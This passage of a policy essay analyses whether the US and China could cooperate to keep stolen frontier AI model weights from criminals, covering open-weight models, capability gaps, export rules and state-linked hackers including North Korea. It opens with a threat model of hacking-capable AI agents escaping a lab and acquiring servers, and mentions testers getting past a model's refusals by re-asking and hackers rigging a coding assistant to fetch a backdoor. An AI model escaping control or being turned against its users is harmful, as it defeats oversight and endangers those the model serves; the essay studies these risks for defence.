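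AI agents are the hardest to judge. Those at OpenAI had more hacking skill than any known terrorist group and started out inside a frontier lab. But they showed no sign of seeking weights, and an escaped agent would still have to steal an expensive server or use somebody's money to pay for one, and then keep it. If an agent managed that, there is no reason to think the damage would stay in the country the agent came from. The premise is plausible for agents, but no public case has tested it. Defenses against outside hackers would not be enough, because the agent is already on the lab's machines.

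## Openly released models as an objection

Anyone can download some of the best models in the world for free. This is an objection to the first premise, which depends on a terrorist group having to steal a dangerous model. Hugging Face's engineers, for example, analyzed the July break-in with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that any ransomware gang could also have downloaded. If open-weight models are almost as good as the secret ones, the United States and China would gain little by guarding the secret ones.

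The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, and its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 141.

Anyone who downloads a model still needs the hardware to run it. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Forkast (2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes and need two eight-chip servers, so running the model costs about as much as running a stolen one. But open release spares a criminal the theft, which is the hardest part. Open release also leaves few working safeguards. In tests for UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past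 the refusals by asking again a few times.

### How far behind the open models are

In July 2026 the British institute put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

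Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's research, has other estimates.

| Who measured it | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, on models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
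| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. The gap in hacking shrank on the British tests, while the gap in general ability grew slightly on Epoch AI's index. The true gap may also be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. But people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting could make those models look worse than they are.

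A lead of a few months can make a big difference. On a test of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to Forkast.

All of these estimates measure how long open models took to match older closed models, not how long they will take to match today's. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to take an open model, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the months between their releases. The British institute warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In October, the best open model, GLM-5.3, was level with the closed models of March or April at the latest, so at best it had only just caught up with Mythos Preview.

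### How much time guarding the weights buys

Suppose that in January an American lab finishes a model with a dangerous ability that no open model has, and that open models take six months to catch up. Criminals who steal the weights in January get the ability six months early. If they steal them in May, they get it two months early, and from July on they have no reason to steal them. Guarding this model therefore delays criminals by at most six months. By July the lab probably has a better model to guard, so good security keeps criminals about six months behind the frontier, even though they eventually get each ability.

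The real figure could be higher or lower. The measured gaps usually start when a company releases a model, but a thief could take the weights as soon as training ends. If the lab spends two months testing the model in private, guarding the weights provides a delay of eight months. Distillation can shorten the delay by helping open developers catch up without anyone stealing weights.

The value of those months depends on what defenders do with them. Six months is useful against hacking, because companies can use the closed model to find and fix flaws in their software before criminals have anything as good. But a published fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. Six months is much less useful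 against biological threats, since even the first COVID vaccines took most of a year to develop.

Guarding the weights achieves very little when a Chinese lab publishes its best models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights on July 27. A thief who stole them on the first day would have had them eleven days before the planned publication, and a theft during testing would have given a somewhat longer lead. The shared interest in security is therefore uneven. Good security at American labs protects China for months, while good security at a Chinese lab that is about to publish its model protects the United States for days or weeks. The exceptions are Chinese models that stay closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus.

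Guarding the weights could keep dangerous abilities from criminals for much longer if developers stopped publishing models that have them, because criminals could no longer wait for a version to download. Whether developers stop depends largely on what the two governments allow and what the Chinese labs choose to do.

### American policy on open release

The US government has mostly encouraged open models. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration credited them with "geostrategic value" and promised them a supportive environment, as MacCarthy and Schonander note. The Biden administration had exempted them from its January 2025 rule on exporting the weights of advanced models, on the grounds that their benefits outweighed the threat, according to Caixin Global's *Detailed explanation of new US export controls on AI chips* (2025). The Trump administration later dropped that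 rule.

In August 2026 the White House presented AI companies with a plan for voluntary government review of advanced models, and the plan exempted open ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). An American open-weight model might still face review later if its abilities improve sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, so it was unclear which models the framework covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

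This exemption is hard to justify as a defense against terrorists because companies that plan to release their weights to everyone skip the review that companies planning to keep their weights secure undergo. It may do little harm for now because the strongest American models are closed.

The government's harshest action of the year also concerned closed models. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government later lifted the restriction on Fable 5.

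### China's open-weight strategy

Chinese companies have good reasons to publish their models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that open release wins them attention, investment and talent, and puts Chinese technology into products around the world. It also suits companies that are short of chips and struggle to serve millions of users while training the next model, because people who download a model run it on their own chips.

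In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a promise that China would keep publishing its best models. Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point was about security and control. On Webster's reading, Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using open models will lead to a crackdown, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. A growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests seems more likely to lead to one.

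Beijing appears to be moving toward more control. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The proposal would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI technology for finding software flaws.

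The ministry's explanation is similar to Bessent's in May. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) write that a spokesperson said the malicious-code technology could endanger China and all of humanity if "non-state actors" obtained it. This is stronger evidence of a shared fear than the 2025 safety framework, because the ministry was justifying rules that would bind Chinese companies.

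Yet the same draft would barely restrict open release. The ministry promised near-automatic licenses for companies that open-source AI technology, and the draft would exempt anything already public. The draft's effect on open models depends largely on whether a general-purpose model that is good at writing malicious code would count as banned technology. Public consultation on the draft closed on November 15, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

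### DeepSeek's new test for open release

On December 3 DeepSeek went further than either government. It will now decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It will compare each new model with the best open and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.

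If the model is weaker than the best open model in an area, DeepSeek can publish it under its standard procedures. If it matches or beats the best open model but not the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must first test it without its outer safeguards, reduce the risks and get approval from an ethics committee. If it reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek can publish the weights only if an analysis shows that the model is safely below certain danger thresholds.

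A rule like this could make guarding weights worthwhile for longer. If DeepSeek holds back a model because criminals might misuse it, the company has secret weights that criminals might want to steal, and the United States has a stake in keeping them secure.

The policy has two weaknesses. First, it relies on expert judgment instead of fixed limits, and DeepSeek's own committee makes the decision. Second, the lower tiers depend on what other developers have published. Once another company releases a more dangerous open model, DeepSeek can publish any weaker model under its standard procedures, even one that would have needed the committee's approval before. That is reasonable for one company, since holding back a model achieves little once criminals can download a better one, but it lets the least careful developer set the standard for the rest.

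### Whether to discuss open models in the talks

American media reported that misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was one of three AI topics scheduled for the May summit, but neither the US nor the Chinese government confirmed it.

MacCarthy and Schonander call making open models safer an unsolved technical problem and would let experts discuss it, but they would not have the United States press China to publish less. They expect Beijing to see such pressure as an attack on its industry. They also point out that Washington places no such limits on American companies, so a US negotiator would be asking China to adopt a rule that the United States has rejected for itself.

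Kristy Loke, a research fellow who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper are more ambitious. In The Wire China in June 2026, they call open-weight models an "unusually promising" subject for cooperation between the two countries. They argue that both governments value these models, and that a disaster involving one could turn the public in both countries against open-weight models. Loke and Casper also think compliance would be easy to check, because researchers anywhere can download a model and test it. They propose a working group of experts that could later develop shared standards for high-risk models.

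American researchers can test a Chinese model once its weights are public, but by then nobody can take it back. To prevent a dangerous release, someone has to test the model while it is still secret, which requires the same trust as inspecting a closed model. Public weights would still let each country check afterward whether the other had kept its word, which could deter cheating.

Both proposals begin with technical exchanges, and MacCarthy and Schonander accept that release restrictions might come up eventually, so the two are closer than they look. Starting with technical exchanges seems sensible, particularly as DeepSeek has just adopted a policy that experts could compare with American ones.

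Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, objects to the idea that closed models are safer. In September he cited the July breach to the UN Security Council because safeguards on closed American models had blocked his company's defenders. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Delangue sees a bigger risk in a few companies and countries controlling powerful AI. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so he has a stake in the argument, but the breach did happen and the defenders needed a model that wouldn't block their work.

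Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replies that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

Delangue's example is a good argument against a general ban on open models, but a weaker argument for publishing the most dangerous ones, because GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being months behind the frontier. Developers could also give vetted defenders access to closed models with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. But a company under attack can't wait weeks for approval, and a Chinese company might never get it.

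### What remains of the first premise

The objection limits the first premise but doesn't defeat it. Stealing weights adds little danger if an open model can already do the same things. The premise therefore holds only for abilities that no open model has yet, and at the current pace open models will gain most of those within about half a year. That delay is still long enough to fix a lot of software that hackers could exploit, but it would hardly matter for biological weapons unless developers also refuse to publish models that provide serious help with them.

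An agreement that covered only theft would therefore be worth having, but its value would depend on developers' decisions about which models to release openly, which it wouldn't cover. A French or Emirati company that published a sufficiently dangerous model would undo the protection as thoroughly as an American or Chinese company would.

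## Contractors and moonlighting hackers who are both state and non-state

The second premise of the case for cooperation is that the two governments can agree on which thieves to stop. They could most easily agree on terrorists, but no known terrorist group seems able to steal frontier weights by itself. The private hackers with the best chance often have ties to a government. The attackers that Anthropic does not claim to stop include about ten non-state groups, some with state backing. If a hacker works for a ministry and also hacks for himself in his spare time, Washington and Beijing may not agree on whether he is a spy or a criminal.

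### Hackers for hire in China

The best public evidence of how such people work comes from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacks for Chinese government agencies. In February 2024, an unidentified person posted its contracts, staff lists and internal chats online. Within days, the security company SentinelOne published *Unmasking I-Soon*, which left open whether the files were genuine. Experts quoted in Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) believed they were, and Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, later published four reports about the files.

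In the files, i-Soon looks like a struggling supplier in a crowded market. Government agencies decide what information they want, private companies compete to provide it, and i-Soon's employees complain about their pay. The analyst group Natto counted 120 agreements: 66 with police bodies, 22 with branches of state security (China's civilian intelligence service), one with the army, and 31 with other agencies, state-owned companies and universities, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community*. A former US defense official who studied the files found that all the clients were at provincial level or below. The officials in Beijing who negotiate with Washington may therefore not know what a local police bureau is buying.

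In March 2025, US prosecutors charged 12 Chinese nationals, including two police officers and eight people from i-Soon. Prosecutors said the company charged police and state security bureaus roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. In some cases China's Ministry of Public Security selected the targets, according to the Associated Press' *US charges Chinese hackers, government officials in broad cyberespionage campaign* (2025). In others, prosecutors said i-Soon hacked first and looked for a buyer afterwards. A hacker who steals data before finding a buyer will sometimes have data that no ministry wants. Prosecutors accused the other two defendants, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, of selling stolen data to a range of customers, only some of whom had government ties.

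The hackers whom security researchers call APT41 mixed the two kinds of work even more thoroughly. In 2020 the United States charged five of them, three of whom worked for the company Chengdu 404. Some of their targets, such as government networks in India and pro-democracy activists in Hong Kong, would mainly interest a spy. But they also used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency, sold stolen video game currency and attacked an anti-poverty charity with ransomware, according to the US Department of Justice's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged* (2020). Chengdu 404 also did business with i-Soon and once sued it over a software contract.

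Despite this evidence, prosecutors did not formally allege that the Chinese state had sponsored the hacking. In the US Department of Justice's *National Security Division Press Conference* (2020), Michael Sherwin, the acting US attorney in Washington, called the hackers proxies on the basis of "breadcrumbs", mainly their choice of victims. One defendant had claimed to be "very close" to China's state security ministry, and expected it to shield him "unless something very big happens". He and his associates had agreed to leave Chinese targets alone. An FBI official concluded that their moneymaking crimes had the government's "tacit approval". The defendant may only have been boasting, and security companies had tracked the group for years without proving whom it worked for, as The China Project's *DOJ sanctions 5 Chinese hackers operating with ‘tacit’ state support* (2020) noted. Industry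 analysts cited in The Nation's *U.S. accuses China of harboring hackers who targeted video game firms* thought the hackers had been criminals before they worked for the state.

### Hacking companies on the American side

The United States and its allies also buy hacking tools from private companies. Trenchant, a division of the American defense contractor L3Harris, makes tools for breaking into phones and browsers and sells them only to the US government and selected allies. Its general manager, Peter Williams, was an Australian who had once worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, according to Lawfare. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. His written contracts with the broker included further payments for technical support. In February 2026 a US court sentenced him to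 87 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The US Treasury also put sanctions on the broker, CyberScoop reported.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes another set of tools, a kit of 23 exploits for breaking into iPhones. In February 2025 a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used it against Ukrainians, and by the end of the year a criminal group operating from China was using it to steal cryptocurrency. Google's researchers could not tell how the kit had spread. Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) reports that two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit, and notes speculation that Williams sold it to Russia.

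If the former employees are right, a Chinese gang robbed people with software that an American contractor helped write for governments. This is probably the closest precedent for what could happen to stolen weights, since exploits are also secret files that work equally well for whoever holds a copy. But nobody can patch a stolen model, while software updates eventually make an exploit useless, as they did with Coruna.

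An important difference between the American and Chinese systems is that Washington prosecuted Williams, while US officials accuse Beijing of protecting hackers who steal for themselves as long as they are also useful to the state. But Chinese officials could fairly reply that Trenchant and i-Soon are in the same business, and that Washington punished Williams because of whom he sold to.

### Russia and Iran

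Russia gets much of the benefit of private hackers without hiring them. The British think tank Chatham House (2026) sorts Russia's proxies by their relationship with the state, from hackers commissioned by intelligence units, to criminal gangs the state tolerates, to companies that merely rent out servers. A group can change categories or belong to two at once. China has also suffered from this arrangement. In 2023, the Russia-based ransomware gang LockBit attacked the American arm of China's largest bank.

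In the newest case, Montenegro extradited Amir Barati to the United States in October 2026. The United States accuses him of hacking universities, companies and government bodies as a member of the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company (Arghire, 2026, *In Rare Move, Alleged Iranian State Hacker Extradited to US*). US prosecutors have said since 2018 that the company stole academic work for the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's military, and that its founders' associates also sold stolen research through websites.

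### How close a hacker is to a state

In 2012 Jason Healey of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposed a ten-level scale for ranking attacks by how responsible a state is for them. It runs from attacks the state prohibits to attacks its own forces carry out together with outsiders. Five levels are enough for the cases here.

| Relation | What the state does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Chooses the target or directs the work | i-Soon's commissioned hacking; Mabna, if US prosecutors are right |
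| Paid on delivery | Buys what the hacker has already stolen | i-Soon's speculative thefts |
| Tolerated | Knows about the hacking and chooses not to stop it | APT41's private crimes, on the American account; LockBit |
| Ignored | Does not look into it | Possibly the Chinese group that used Coruna |
| Hunted | Tries to catch the hacker | Williams, once the United States found out |

North Korean units that steal money on their government's orders would go in the top row, although their thefts look like ordinary crime.

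A hacker's place on the scale depends on which state is judging. The United States pursued Williams, but if his tools reached the Russian government, Russia paid him on delivery through a broker. A hacker's place can also change from one job to the next. APT41's members may have worked to order for the state one week and used the same tools to rob game companies the next.

There is also no agreed point on the scale at which a hack becomes the state's own act. Under the International Court of Justice's rule, a state is responsible for private hackers only if it has "effective control" over what they do. Chatham House (2026) explains that paying them, suggesting targets or tolerating their attacks is not enough. Only the top row of the table meets this test, and perhaps not all of it. Security analysts usually set a much lower threshold. *Cyber Red Flags*, a study by the European think tank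 interface, counts any attack that a state at least encouraged as state-backed. Most of i-Soon's and APT41's work meets the lower threshold but not the higher one, so one government can call it state hacking while the other calls it private crime, and both can cite a respectable definition.

### A contractor with stolen weights

Suppose a contractor in Chengdu makes his living hacking for provincial police bureaus. In March, working for himself, he breaks into an American lab and copies the weights of its best model. In April he offers them to a state security bureau, which turns him down. In June he sells them to a ransomware gang, and by September the gang is using the model to attack hospitals in several countries.

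The March theft was private because nobody ordered it. It would probably still be private in law if the bureau had let contractors know that it would pay well for weights, but most American officials would then call it state theft.

April is harder to judge. The bureau can't tell whether the file is genuine without getting a copy and running it. An officer who tests the model and keeps the copy has taken the weights, even without paying. Even if the bureau never touches the file, it now knows that a contractor in its province has stolen weights and is looking for a buyer. If it does nothing, his status changes from "ignored" to "tolerated".

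Under a 2015 UN norm, states should not knowingly let people use their territory for such attacks. Most of the states that have published a view consider this a binding duty. The United States does not consider it binding under customary law, according to Chatham House, so it would have a weak case for calling the bureau's silence illegal. By June, both governments would condemn the sale to the gang, but they could not undo it.

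Proving any of this would be difficult. The lab's logs might show how the intruder got in, and his tools might match those used in earlier attacks for Chinese agencies. Lawyers already debate cases like this. *Scenario 14*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia, involves a ransomware attack on hospitals. The hackers' ties to their state are unclear, but their methods resemble those of an earlier state operation. In the Chengdu case, such a resemblance would be misleading because the contractor uses the same tools for his private jobs. Only he and the bureau know about the April meeting. American intelligence might have intercepted a message about it, but publishing the message could expose the source. Investigations can go wrong even inside a single company. SecurityWeek reported that Williams blamed a developer at Trenchant for a leak and fired him.

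Washington would probably respond as it did in 2020, by indicting the contractor and saying that Beijing had tacitly approved. Beijing would probably say that it opposes all hacking, that the United States had offered no proof, and that the man was at most a common criminal. On these facts, each side would be partly right. Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), in a joint American and Chinese study, concluded that the two countries' different views of public attribution were increasingly harming their relations. A model leak would be a bad time for that argument, because the first few days offer the best chance of stopping the file from spreading.

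Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, warned analysts against "attribution fixation", the belief that they cannot say which country was behind an attack until the technical forensics are complete. His scale of state responsibility lets a government consider which state should be held responsible for an attack even if nobody knows who carried it out. This helps in the Chengdu case, where China could reasonably be expected to act against the contractor whether or not it had sent him. But it works only if China accepts that it is responsible for him.

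### Disowning, shielding or arresting a proxy

An agreement against "non-state actors" would still let a government easily disown a contract hacker who stole model weights, because he was never on its payroll. The government could then join others in condemning the theft while keeping anything it had bought from him.

It could also shield him, especially if he knew a lot about earlier jobs. The APT41 defendant expected protection unless something very big happened. Selling a frontier model to a gang that attacks hospitals might well be big enough, particularly if some of the hospitals were Chinese. Beijing has an obvious reason to enforce the rule against attacking domestic targets, and a gang with a stolen model could easily break it.

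Or the government could arrest him and other contractors as part of a campaign against cybercrime. Washington would welcome the arrests, but they would not prove a change of policy. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil at American request, but the cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. A crackdown can also give the state more control over whom contractors sell to. If China jailed only those who sold stolen weights to gangs, the rest would learn to take them only to a ministry. Washington did something similar when it convicted Williams, warning other contractors not to sell abroad while leaving Trenchant's normal business alone.

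Such a crackdown would still make both countries safer from terrorists. But the United States would also be helping China run a more disciplined spying industry, and that drawback belongs under the third premise.

### Rules about the act instead of the thief

The two governments could avoid much of this trouble by making rules that apply to an act no matter who commits it. International criminal law already works roughly this way. A court can convict a hacker of a war crime without first deciding whether he was working for a state.

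A ban on passing stolen frontier weights to criminal or terrorist groups seems much more realistic than a ban on stealing them. Neither country's intelligence services have much to gain from passing weights to such groups, but a ban on theft would cover both governments' own spies, and neither government would be likely to keep it. The narrower ban could not cover every private buyer, because a ministry that stole weights would probably want to share them with its own country's AI companies and would not sign away the right to do so.

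Under such a rule, nobody would have to settle who sent the contractor in March. The United States could tell China that a particular model had been stolen and that the thief seemed to be in Chengdu, and China would have to try to stop the sale, whatever the bureau had said in April. The second premise is therefore much more plausible if the two governments only have to agree on who must never receive the weights. They would still need a common list of criminal and terrorist groups, but they should be able to agree fairly easily on ransomware gangs.

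A bureau could evade the rule by claiming that it had never heard of the contractor, and the United States would struggle to show otherwise. The rule also would not prevent careless transfers, because it would ban only deliberate ones. A bureau that had bought stolen weights might well have them run by a company like i-Soon, which could not keep its own contracts secret.

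## North Korea as a test of who counts as a rogue actor

The United States and China can probably agree on ransomware gangs, but North Korea is a much harder case for the second premise. An agreement about "non-state actors" would not cover it, because it is a government. But it robs companies as a gang would, has nuclear weapons, and is under UN sanctions that both countries voted for. It also depends on China for most of its trade.

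Leaving North Korea out would create a serious gap because it is probably better at theft than any criminal gang. The fullest public account of its hacking is *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven countries that includes the United States, South Korea and Japan. The report describes a national program nearly as sophisticated as China's and Russia's. That suggests its best operations rank as OC4 on RAND's scale, one class above criminal gangs and terrorists.

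38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the MSMT report one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korean hacking. But much of the report relies on intelligence from unnamed member governments, so outsiders can't check everything in it.

### Thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges

North Korea's hackers mostly steal cryptocurrency. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) counted at least $1.19 billion stolen in 2024 and estimated that such thefts brought in about a third of the country's foreign currency that year. The most successful group, which the FBI calls TraderTraitor, belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency.

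In February 2025 TraderTraitor stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The hackers began with a developer at Safe{Wallet}, a company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. MSMT thinks they posed as recruiters and sent the developer a coding test that hid malicious code. The code probably infected the developer's computer, which gave the hackers access to the company's cloud account. They then altered the page Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. On February 21 the staff approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, which gave the hackers control of the wallet.

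The theft from Binance, the world's largest exchange, was about four times as big. Hackers took more than $6.3 billion in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed TraderTraitor again, as Greig reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance had to close for several days. Blockchain security experts estimated that about $3 billion of it had been frozen by early November. Futurism later reported that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

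In its notice about Bybit, the FBI lists dozens of wallet addresses but does not explain how it knows who controls them. Private companies that trace cryptocurrency also blame North Korea for both thefts, so the FBI is probably right, but Beijing could still dispute the attribution.

### Fake recruiters and fake employees

Sham job interviews are a standard North Korean method. In 2024 a second group, CryptoCore, posed as recruiters and contacted more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies in over a dozen countries, according to MSMT.

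North Korea also has its IT workers get remote jobs under false or borrowed names and hand over most of their pay. MSMT estimates that they earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024. One worker ran at least twelve false identities and used some of them as references for the others.

The company Nisos infiltrated a group of these workers that used AI in job interviews and ran a "laptop farm" in the United States (Mascellino, *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, 2026). In a laptop farm, a local helper keeps employers' laptops running so that workers abroad can log in through them and appear to be in the country. The fraud has since spread to jobs in healthcare and sales (The Hacker News, *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales*, 2026).

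Most of these workers seem to want a salary, but some also steal. In March 2024 a developer who was probably North Korean used inside access to take $62.5 million from the online game Munchables. The thieves gave the money back the next day, apparently because they couldn't launder it fast enough. Since late 2024, workers who have lost their jobs have increasingly threatened to publish their former employers' source code and other private data.

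### Would these methods work against an AI lab?

North Korean hackers' most promising method against a lab is probably to pose as recruiters. An engineer's laptop would not hold the weights, but it might hold logins for systems closer to them. Anthropic's rule that a second employee must approve moving the weights might not stop the hackers, since Bybit was robbed even though it required several people to approve a transfer. Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its systems would be harder to beat, because copying out the weights takes far longer than a cryptocurrency transfer.

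A fake employee would have more trouble reaching the weights, because frontier labs restrict access to a small number of people, most of whom presumably meet their colleagues in person. The labs' suppliers are an easier target. Contractors at data-labeling firms got into Mythos Preview in April, and North Korea could try to place workers at similar firms.

Hackers can also get in through coding assistants. Google found that suspected North Korean hackers had changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, inside several cryptocurrency companies so that it downloaded a backdoor, according to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026). Engineers at AI labs use similar tools.

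The evidence that North Korea has targeted AI companies themselves is much weaker. MSMT lists AI among the sectors that the IT workers targeted in Europe in 2024. That category could include any company that builds something with AI, and the listing does not show that anyone was after frontier weights.

North Korea seems to want models that nobody else can monitor or switch off. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians said that Kimsuky, a North Korean spying group, had set up tools for running AI models on its own machines, according to Reuters' *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026). The tools Genians named, such as Ollama, normally run published models, often on an ordinary computer. But North Korea could also afford the servers for a stolen frontier model. One percent of the Binance money that remained unfrozen is about $33 million, which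 would rent about 95 eight-chip servers for a year at $29,000 a month each, if North Korea could fool a cloud company into renting to it.

North Korea might also sell the weights. In 2024, North Korean hackers offered stolen data, including some from NASA, to a Russian-speaking ransomware group called Stormous, according to MSMT. An agreement to keep weights from gangs would therefore be incomplete if North Korea could still steal them and pass them on.

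Stolen weights would also be easier to keep than stolen money. Investigators froze almost half of the Binance haul because the thieves had to move it through exchanges and other services. Nobody can freeze a copied model, and the thief doesn't need to launder it.

Current security is probably too weak to rule out North Korea stealing model weights. In December the Financial Times reported on reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). Defending against North Korea's best hackers would require SL4. If the United States and China count North Korea as a rogue actor, they therefore commit their labs to much more expensive security than the labs would need against terrorists.

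### North Korean operations on Chinese soil

North Korea runs much of this business from China. MSMT estimates that 1,000 to 1,500 North Korean IT workers were there in early 2025, compared with 150 to 300 in Russia and a few dozen in Laos. They usually work for front companies. One, Kyonghung, had fifteen people living in the dormitory of a clothing factory near the border city of Dandong. They built gambling websites and posed as Chinese freelancers by putting their own photos on other people's identity cards. Another front company belongs to the ministry that runs North Korea's nuclear weapons program.

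The stolen money also passes through China. North Korean hackers sell cryptocurrency to Chinese brokers, who pay for it in yuan, often into accounts in the names of Chinese citizens. MSMT found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks. Besides exchanging money, two employees of a Shenzhen company allegedly helped plan thefts between 2020 and 2022.

None of this shows that the Chinese government directs the thefts or profits from them, but it has known about some of the people involved for years. Since 2023, MSMT members have given China the names of several brokers, with details such as photos, passport information and bank account numbers. In 2024 one member also told China about four groups of IT workers. MSMT writes that China did not indicate in either case that it had taken any action. That looks more like "tolerated" than "ignored" on the scale used for Chinese contract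 hackers.

China has taken some action, though. Throughout 2024 it sent home groups of up to a few hundred North Korean workers, including IT workers. In March 2025 it reportedly arrested a North Korean IT worker accused of stealing information about Chinese military technology. It may also have acted against some of the brokers without telling the countries that named them.

The arrest and the apparent inaction fit a pattern in which China acts only when the victim is Chinese. Two examples can't prove this, but the pattern resembles the understanding that APT41's hackers seem to have had with the Chinese state. If it holds, Beijing would try hard to stop North Korea from stealing a Chinese lab's weights, but much less hard if the lab were American.

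### The sanctions record

On paper, the United States and China agreed about North Korea long ago. Between 2006 and 2017 the Security Council passed ten resolutions that imposed, extended or tightened sanctions on the country, and China voted for all of them. A 2016 resolution put the Reconnaissance General Bureau on the sanctions list and required every country to expel anyone working for it. A 2017 resolution gave countries until December 2019 to send home North Koreans earning money on their territory. Under that resolution, the thousand or more North Korean IT workers in China should have left years ago.

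Cooperation has since weakened greatly. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions that the United States had proposed after a series of missile tests. Particle News' *US briefs UN on DPRK sanctions evasion* notes that in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's panel of experts, which had reported on violations since 2009, and China abstained. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) began in October 2024 as a replacement for the panel. China is not a member, and North Korea calls the group illegal and says its findings on hacking are fabricated.

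The abstention is weak evidence of China's views, because Russia's veto would have prevailed even if China had voted in favor. China's 2022 veto is better evidence that it no longer wants to add pressure on North Korea. But the earlier resolutions are still in force, and they name the agency behind TraderTraitor. So for North Korea, agreeing on the culprit is the easy part of the second premise, because China has already agreed. The thefts still continue, partly from Chinese territory.

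### Does Beijing see a common enemy?

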